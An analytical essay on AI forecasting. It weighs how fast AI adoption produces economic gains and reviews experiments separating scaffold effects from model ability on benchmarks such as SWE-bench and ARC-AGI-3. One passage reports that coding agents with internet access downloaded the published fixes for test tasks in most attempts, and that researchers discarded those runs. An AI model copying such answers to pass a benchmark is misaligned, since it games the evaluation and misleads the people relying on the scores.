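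Where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption can lag decades behind the invention of new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used Transformers. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

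Adoption is slow in ordinary uses too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did, because a PC cost far more and its owners used it more intensively.

Reasoning training is the clearest example of unhobbling, in which an existing model gains capability with little extra compute. Yet the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

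However, OpenAI fixed much of this by itself. GPT-5 came with a switch that automatically sends hard questions to a reasoning model, and use of these models rose sharply without any firm having to redesign anything. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat this as good product design, but it also shows that a laboratory can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption for everyone at once.

### Unhobbling as work for firms

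Other items on Aschenbrenner's list are harder for a laboratory to deliver. A developer can train a model to use accounting software, but each firm has to decide which accounts it may open, how much it may spend without approval, and who takes the blame for a wrong payment. A longer context lets a model read every document a firm has, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations also have a lot of knowledge that no one wrote down. Some of what a model needs to learn therefore differs by industry and, for complex work, by firm. Firms may also refuse to share private data with an AI company, and in fields such as health care the law may forbid it.

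They expect most real applications to need a lot of ordinary software around the model. Social media recommendation systems, for example, use very general machine learning but also contain business rules and other hand-written code, which can run to around a million lines.

OpenAI has started to do some of this work for its customers. Its "forward deployed engineers" help companies such as John Deere fit models into their business, and work directly with farmers on personalised advice about spraying pesticides. OpenAI's decision to send engineers suggests that customers need more than a better model. But a supplier can reuse what it learns from one customer with the next, so the work may not have to start from nothing in every firm.

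### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner agreed that models short of a full remote worker would need "tons of schlep". In Situational Awareness, he expected firms to change their workflows and build infrastructure before these models earned them much, and said that societal choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law. He disagreed with the economists about what would happen next. He thought an agent that can do the whole job of a remote employee should be far easier to integrate, because a firm could give it an account and a manager, as it would any new hire. If laboratories finished building such an agent before firms had adapted to the weaker models, which he thought plausible, the value firms get from AI would rise slowly for some years and then suddenly jump, in what he called a "sonic boom".

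The strength of this argument is that firms already have the complementary assets for human workers, including job descriptions, shared documents, managers, and procedures for correcting mistakes. A firm can therefore hire ten people without redesigning its offices. If an agent can use these assets as a person would, the firm has little left to build.

David's history gives a reason for doubt, because the first electric motors were also drop-in replacements. Owners put them where the steam engine had been and gained little until they changed the factory. But the comparison may be unfair to Aschenbrenner. Replacing a steam engine saved some of the cost of power, a modest part of a factory's expenses. An agent that replaces office workers would save wages, which are most of an office's expenses. A firm could then gain a good deal before reorganising, and more afterwards.

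In *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. One of their reasons is that the cost and value of a task tend to fall once machines can do it, and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. So the jobs that a "drop-in" worker must cover would keep changing.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, who had divided AI progress into scale and schlep, that models can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations doing real tasks. He said this limits how quickly they learn. Cotra asked whether better models might apply what they learn in areas where data is easy to collect to areas where it isn't. Much of the disagreement depends on the answer. If skills transfer well enough, an agent could arrive at a firm nearly ready to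 work; otherwise it would have to learn each job on site. The models of 2026 are bad at learning on the job, so Aschenbrenner's expectation of easy integration assumes that laboratories will first solve long-term memory.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is the best place to test the two views, because coding agents are among the most capable, programmers adopted them quickly, and few regulations limit their use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They linked the developers' activity to records of their AI tool use and compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

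Much less of the increase in coding reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% gain in coding activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the interactive tools produced 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

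They explain the gap with a weak-link model, in which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above 1 they replace each other fairly easily.

A simplified formula shows how strict a limit 0.25 implies. Let C be the amount of coding work, H the amount of human work on deciding, checking and approving, and R the number of releases, all equal to 1 before AI:

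R = (0.57 × C⁻³ + 0.43 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The weights of 0.57 and 0.43 are chosen here so that a 180% increase in coding gives 30% more releases.

| Coding work | Human work | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.32 |

Another tenfold increase in coding adds almost nothing, while doubling the human part takes releases from 1.30 to 2.32. This suggests that better coding agents may not transform the industry by themselves, but the same formula predicts a jump in releases if AI can ever do the human part. Automating one half of the process brings little, and nearly all the gain comes when the other half is automated too, which is close to Aschenbrenner's sonic boom. Economists' findings of weak links today therefore don't rule out a sudden rise later.

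The figures slightly favour his view. From the interactive to the autonomous tools, the gain in commits rose from 140% to 180% and the gain in releases from 20% to 30%. With human work fixed, the formula gives a rise of only one or two points in releases for that much extra coding, so the autonomous agents may have begun to take over some of the checking and approving. The difference could also be noise, and a formula with two inputs is a crude model of a software team.

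### Can better models remove the last human steps?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, use these results to argue that the human part of the work will remain. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses the middle layer, while people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They cite the study's roughly eightfold increase in lines of code next to the 30% gain in releases, although the tools that produced the eightfold increase raised releases by 20%.

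They argue that writing code was never the bottleneck. In earlier studies, developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, a developer at the low end could produce about 10% more, and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much. Supervising agents also takes effort. In one set of recorded sessions, developers kept only 44% of the code their agents wrote, though they were volunteers from open-source projects and may not be typical.

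Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers resist AI for reasons other than capability. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of delivery, in which teams must test everything because "today's AI is so unreliable", since a more reliable agent would need less testing. They also argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and norms. This is partly a recommendation, and a firm under pressure from competitors might choose otherwise where the law allows it. Their argument is stronger for deciding what to build, because someone has to know what customers and managers want, and often nobody has written this down.

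Employment data show no sign of a jump so far. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies have reasons not to tick it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because firms tend to respond by hiring more slowly. Federal Reserve economists found such an effect among software engineers, whose employment is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than the economists would expect without AI.

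### Adoption, profits and revenue

Surveys of firms show a similar gap between use and results. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. The J-curve would produce this pattern while firms are still building, but so would agents that don't work. The profit figure also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would stay flat even if the firms that already benefited were now gaining much more.

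The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The survey question did not change over that period. At a steady six points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. If adoption follows the usual S-curve, which steepens towards the middle, it would take about three and a half. Either would be much quicker than electrification, but using AI at all is a much smaller step than reorganising around it.

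AI developers' revenue has grown far faster than either survey would suggest. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August, also citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Aschenbrenner predicted a period in which the economic value from these models would grow tenfold "every year or two". If the Axios figure is right, OpenAI's revenue grew that much in about two years.

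Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. For a firm early in a J-curve, spending on AI is part of the upfront investment. The two companies' combined reported revenue is about $135 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of US output, and some of it comes from abroad. Sales can therefore grow tenfold without moving national productivity much.

The growth in revenue counts against the slowest version of the normal-technology view, because many customers are paying more each year, long before most firms have reorganised. But it is not the sonic boom Aschenbrenner described, which he tied to an agent that could do a remote worker's whole job. No such agent was on sale in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, especially if AI systems come to improve themselves.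 In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near that, but this looks less certain now that AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic.

Economists could test the two views by comparing firms that adopt the same new agent. If only firms that had already reorganised their work gain, integration is the bottleneck, and forecasters should expect economic effects to trail new capabilities by years. If firms that changed nothing gain almost as much as those that reorganised, and the gap narrows with each new model, the missing pieces were mostly in the models.

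## What scaffolds add when the model is held fixed

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by keeping the model fixed, changing only the scaffold, and giving both versions the same tasks. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the scaffold is responsible. Cognition's figures for Devin fell short of this standard because Devin may have run on a different model from its baselines, but several groups have now run the experiment with the model fixed.

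### From 5% to nearly 40%

Aschenbrenner cites an early METR comparison in which GPT-4 solved 5% of a set of agent tasks as a base model, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. He does not separate the effects of these three improvements, but METR (2024) varied the training and the scaffold separately, and most of the gain came from the training.

METR assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering GPQA's science questions with a web browser. With a basic scaffold that let the model do little more than run commands and short programs, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30%. METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files, reworked the prompts and, in the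 most elaborate version, had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model pick the best one. The success rate rose to 38%.

About 25 of the 33 points therefore came from further training and 8 from the scaffold. The 8-point gain is not statistically significant, nor is it purely due to the scaffold, because the second model was a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that gains after pre-training can be as large as those from a new model generation, but little of the gain here came from scaffolds.

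The split is rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may be too low and the share from training too high. It also never tried the elaborate scaffold on the base model, so the order in which it made the changes may affect the split. Scaffolding might also have added more, since METR left some obvious techniques untried. But a scaffold can also hurt performance, and two popular open-source ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

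### Plain scaffolds against commercial ones

By 2026, companies had put far more work into scaffolds, and some readers doubted METR's time horizons because METR still used simple ones. In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with two commercial products. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It measured GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions before each step. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned them to their own models.

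METR judged the differences with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a random sample of the results, recalculating both time horizons and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

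The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for this scaffold, but it doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. A shortage of tokens probably does not explain the tie. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed.

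### Similar scores, different costs

Choosing a scaffold can matter much more for cost than for success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48 to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax 38 to 46%, so the widest gap for one model was 8 points, or four tasks. (Their separate count of failures implies slightly fewer solved tasks and a widest gap of 10 points.)

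Vats and Golev then divided all the tokens that each agent used, including those on failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Goose and 1.15 million in one called OpenCode, a 41-fold difference. The agents took a similar number of turns, so OpenCode must have used far more tokens in each one. Vats and Golev assume that using 40 times the tokens costs 40 times as much. That estimate is probably too high, because providers charge less for text they have already processed and the scaffolds do not all report tokens in the same way.

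The scaffolds also affected how the agents failed. Goose never handed in a finished but wrong solution in 100 attempts, by Vats and Golev's classification, while the third scaffold, OpenHands, did so 14 times. This difference would matter to a user who has to check the work, even if both agents solved the same number of tasks.

### Thirty-five versions of one scaffold

If scaffold engineering steadily unlocked ability, later versions of a scaffold should solve more tasks with the same model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code CLI, Alibaba's coding scaffold. They hosted one Qwen model themselves so that it would not change during the study, and ran every release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

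The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but were not significantly better at solving tasks. According to Vaughan's summary in *Don't Blame the LLM*, the releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%. The correlation between a release's place in the sequence and its score was 0.208, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 23% of the time if there were no trend.

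Luck may account for most of the 16-point range across releases. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. That benchmark has 500 tasks, while each of the 35 scores here rests on only 100 attempts, so the standard deviation should be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points. The highest and lowest of 35 such scores would typically differ by about four standard deviations, or 14 points.

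So the researchers' explanations of good and bad releases have little to explain. For example, they found that releases with many new features tended to do better and that changes to context management often went with worse results. Vaughan goes further and concludes that when a coding agent gets worse, the scaffold is almost always to blame. The study can't show this, because it tested only one model. It also stopped each attempt after ten minutes, which may have hurt the later releases, since they did more work per task.

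### Swapping the scaffold or running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They tested all seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and four of them on another 447. As a control, they repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically flipped the result between pass and fail on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model flipped 26%. Averaged over the seven models, scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in the minimal scaffold and 38 in OpenCode. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools changed the older Opus 5's score by at most one task.

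Two pairs of model and scaffold did stand out. Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the 447 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, 33 of which failed. Claude Code does prompt the model to continue, and only one attempt failed because of the limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate on the hard tasks was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the minimal scaffold, but the gap shrank to under 2 points on the larger set.

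Costs varied more. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Even so, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it and only 104 in Claude Code.

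These results don't rule out small gains. A comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. One on 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Liu and Han also found that a new tool can raise a score for the wrong reason. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

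### Larger gaps on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions that may require a general assistant to search the web, read files and combine several facts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan before acting, using five models. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was only 4 percentage points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one.

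Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier level, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained at least as much as the weakest.

The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault between Anthropic's service and the testing software, and it shrinks to 14 points if those count as wrong answers. ReAct also had different tools, with a browser instead of the web search that the planning scaffolds used. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools as each other and beat ReAct by similar margins, so better tools may explain much of the gain. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A separate planning step may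 help mainly because it gives such a model a chance to reason, in which case reasoning models would gain less from it.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The biggest gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, at first tested all models in the same simple scaffold, now called the Standard harness.

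*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the benchmark's official scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before each action and to keep it as the conversation continues, but the scaffold discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

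OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and Codex already worked this way, so the change removed a handicap that existed only in the test.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of scaffold on games it keeps partly private, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

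| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores are 37 points apart, and the higher one cost about $19,000 for the whole test, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. A possible explanation for the odd drop from 35.2% to 17.5% at low effort is that a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

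ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. ARC Prize will report both scores, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Both readings are reasonable, but mixing them would mislead a forecaster. Sol scored 7.8% on the partly private games in the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement between the two models is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would credit the new model with the 37 points that came from the scaffold.

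### Why some gaps are small and others large

| Comparison | Models | Scaffolds | Widest gap in success for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024, agent tasks | GPT-4 | Basic against elaborate | 8 points, not significant |
| METR, 2026, time horizon | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Plain against commercial | No significant difference |
| Vats and Golev, command line | 2 | 3 | 8 points |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues, software fixes | 1 | 35 releases | 16 points, no significant trend |
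| Liu and Han, software fixes | 7 | 3 | 14 points on 45 tasks, 9 on 447 |
| Starace, general assistant | 5 | 3 | 28 points (Opus), or 23 (Haiku) with faulty runs counted |
| ARC Prize, unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | About 80 points at low effort, 37 between the best scores |

The large gaps with a known cause arise when one scaffold withholds something the model needs. The Standard harness withheld Astra's earlier reasoning, and OpenCode did not let a model finish a response that had hit the length limit. Liu and Han cite an extreme case in which one scaffold scored 19.1% on a programming benchmark with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. The small gaps arise between scaffolds that all run commands, return the results and keep enough of the history. Beyond these basics, extra instructions, specialised tools and voting have added little that researchers could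 detect.

The kind of task probably matters too. A programming agent that forgets something can reread the files and rerun the tests. In an unfamiliar game, the rules a model has worked out may exist only in its reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes the reasoning deletes most of what the model has learned.

None of these experiments compares a scaffold with no scaffold. A model that can't run commands would solve hardly any of METR's server tasks, so the first working scaffold adds a great deal even though the next adds little. A working scaffold is not enough, though, because the base model METR tested solved only 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training. Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied much less.

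### What a model can absorb from its scaffold

If a scaffold only draws out ability that a model already has, the model should be able to learn to manage without it. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this idea in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They used a small model inside a scaffold as the teacher, then trained a student, a model of the same size with no scaffold, on step-by-step records of the teacher's work.

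Some of their tests used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, and others used bracket sequences in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. One scaffold estimated after each step how likely the model was still to succeed, and undid the step if the chances had fallen. Another searched the most promising moves first, the same general approach as LATS, the tree-search scaffold in the 2023 survey. In both, the same-size student stayed below its teacher. More records, longer training and different record formats did not close the gap.

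Three changes did help:

- Larger students caught up with the teacher and eventually passed it.
- When the scaffold was simpler, and merely deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error, a same-size student matched it on familiar problems, though not fully on unfamiliar ones.
- In an arithmetic test with 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of them did as well alone as in a scaffold. Models that wrote out fewer did much worse alone.

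Some of the arithmetic scaffold's advantage came from its checker, which recognised every correct step. Few real tasks allow such a checker.

They found the same pattern with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition maths. Their scaffold collected 64 attempts at each problem, then combined them in groups of four until one answer was left, using 85 model calls in all. It solved 43.6% of the problems, while the model alone solved about 31% and the same-size student about 36%, so the student recovered roughly two-fifths of the gain. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap, but a larger model is probably better at maths to begin with, so this doesn't show how much it learned from the scaffold.

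### Why a small student can fall short

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about finding a route through a network of one-way links. Suppose a model can only answer whether a link runs from one given point to another, which takes a single lookup. A scaffold can use these answers to find out whether any route leads from a start to a target. It checks which points the start links to, marks them as visited, does the same for each of those points, and continues until it reaches the target or runs out of new points. With 1,000 points, this requires at most a million questions (1,000 × 1,000) and a list of visited points.

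The student has to answer from the whole map at once. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so without a chain of thought it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however large the map is. Computer scientists have shown, under standard assumptions, that such a network can compute only what a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can. Most of them believe TC⁰ circuits can't solve the route problem in general, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student of this kind can match the scaffold on every map.

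A short chain of thought doesn't change this. Suppose the student may write a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The map of 1,000 points is a table of a million entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. If each token were a 0 or a 1, there would be only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible chains of 20 tokens. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, so the short chain adds nothing the circuit could not already do. This argument doesn't apply to a chain as long as the search, because the student can then carry out the search in writing.

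The theorem applies only to the hardest maps and to models that write a logarithmic number of tokens. Today's reasoning models write far more than that, often thousands. The theorem also probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the maths test, where the student had to fit 85 calls' worth of work into a single answer and might have failed for more ordinary reasons.

### Was the ability in the model all along?

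ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of hobbling. OpenAI had trained its models to use their earlier reasoning, but the Standard harness removed it. When the adapter restored that reasoning, the score rose without any new training, so the models already had the ability.

The route problem doesn't fit, because a printed table of links could answer the scaffold's queries as well as the model does, and nobody would say the table has a latent ability to plan routes. The table only supplies the links that the scaffold searches. When a scaffold gets a better maths answer from 85 calls to a small model, some of the ability similarly belongs to the combination of model and scaffold. To match that result alone, the model would need to be larger or write much longer answers, and both take more computing.

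A strong enough model can also build part of the scaffold itself. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find its way, then to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Liu and Han's minimal scaffold, which had only a command line, did about as well as the commercial ones. For models like these, a scaffold mainly has to supply a place to run code and keep notes.

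## Whether the gains are a one-time stock or a recurring source

The strongest models now need so little scaffolding that developers may already have collected most of the gains from it. If the gains from other unhobblings run out in the same way, forecasters can't extrapolate recent gains into the 2030s. But the gains could last as long as base models improve if new handicaps keep appearing as models get stronger.

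### Three simple models

Let U(t) be the total gain from unhobbling after t years, in OOMs of effective compute. One possibility is a fixed stock, in which models have a limited set of handicaps and each year's work leaves fewer to remove:

U(t) = Umax × (1 − e^(−kt))

Umax is the total gain available, and k sets how fast developers achieve it. With k = 0.5, they have achieved 39% of it after one year and 86% after four.

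Another possibility is a steady flow, in which developers keep finding improvements worth u OOMs a year:

U(t) = u × t

The third is a refilling stock. Here a stronger base model has more ability to draw out, so Umax grows. If it starts at M and rises by c each year, and developers collect what remains at the same rate k as before, the total is:

U(t) = c × t + (M − c/k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

The exponential term shrinks toward zero over time, so the yearly gain approaches c. If c is zero, the formula reduces to the one for a fixed stock.

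The table uses illustrative values. Umax and M are 3 OOMs, k is 0.5 and u is 0.5 OOMs a year. The value of c is 0.3, which assumes that base models improve by 1 OOM a year and that each OOM reveals another 0.3 OOMs of possible unhobbling.

| Years | Fixed stock | Steady flow | Refilling stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
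| Gain in year 8 alone | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The fixed and refilling stocks differ by only 0.2 OOMs after two years, well within the error of any estimate of unhobbling, but by almost 2 OOMs after eight. A short record therefore can't distinguish them, although they imply very different forecasts.

Suppose scores rise in line with effective compute and unhobbling begins on a particular date. If the gains are a fixed stock, scores jump and then return to their old slope. A steady flow makes the slope permanently steeper, and a refilling stock produces both a jump and a steeper slope. But a steady flow that had been running for years would leave no bend, because the old slope would already include it. A bend therefore shows that something changed, but unhobbling may still have contributed to progress if the line is straight.

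### Why the gains might run out

A developer can give a model a web browser only once. If a context is already long enough to hold everything relevant to a task, making it longer doesn't help with that task. Unhobbling also has a natural end point, because once a model can use the same tools, notes and time as a person, its remaining limits are limits of ability.

Davidson and colleagues describe some enhancements as possible "one time gains", such as majority voting and best-of-n, in which a system writes several solutions and submits the one with the highest rating. They call these techniques obvious and doubt that there are much better ways to choose among solutions. Their survey partly contradicts this, because best-of-n depends on the quality of the ratings, which process supervision improved considerably.

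Developers can also repeat the same technique on a larger scale. In the AlphaCode experiments, a model with 300 million parameters that chose from a million attempts beat a model with 9 billion parameters that chose from a thousand, even though the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. But this gain came from generating a thousand times as many attempts, so counting it as the removal of a new handicap would be misleading.

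Aschenbrenner himself expected many gains to run out. In an addendum to the chapter, Situational Awareness describes the 2020s as a decade of "one-time gains". He estimated that effective compute would grow by more than 10 OOMs over the decade, whereas Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best. He had three reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Spending on a single cluster could rise from about $1 million to $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 116 years.
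- Chips had improved unusually fast because designers were specialising them for AI, partly by using less precise numbers. By the end of the decade there would be little left to specialise.
- Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because companies could not keep increasing their research budgets and staff so quickly.

He says unhobblings are probably finite, but only in a parenthesis to his point about algorithms. This fits the fixed-stock model, though he doesn't estimate the size of the stock or when it will run out. His forecast for 2027 needs the stock to last only a few years, but a forecast for 2035 would need an estimate of how much is left.

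### Why they might continue

Davidson and colleagues give two arguments for continued gains, and each supports a different account of them. One is that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, as they do from chain of thought and tools. Similarly, putting solved examples in the prompt helped small models little, while large ones could learn a new task from the examples alone. They conclude that new enhancements will become usable as models grow, which would refill the stock of gains.

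The other argument for a recurring source is that researchers keep improving on earlier enhancements. Some added a planning step to chain of thought, others had the model ask itself follow-up questions, and others fine-tuned it on its own reasoning. These improvements could be a steady flow or the last of a fixed stock, and the size of each new gain distinguishes the two. The planning method needed no solved examples, but it did about as well as ordinary chain of thought and only sometimes better, so it added less than chain of thought had. Then, in 2024, reasoning training brought a gain of around 10 times, which a nearly empty stock could not have supplied.

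Stronger models can also make an enhancement unnecessary. Reasoning models write out their steps without a special prompt, and elaborate scaffolds add little to the performance of the best programming models. The stock of available gains could therefore shrink in one area while it grows in another. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large the combined gain could be. They suggest that researchers look for a ceiling on it, so that policymakers could judge how much more dangerous an existing model might become.

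### A jump or a steeper slope

The best available test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a break, trying 5,000 dates for it. In the best fit, the break fell on 8 April 2024, and the slope rose about 90%, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When they resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit beat a single straight line in 90% of the samples on one standard measure and in about 80% on a stricter one.

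The apparent steady flow of gains from 2024 could also be a one-time jump, because the method requires its two lines to meet and so turns any jump in the data into a steeper slope. The date of the break is also odd, because OpenAI released the preview of o1 five months later, after even the latest date in the interval, 19 August 2024.

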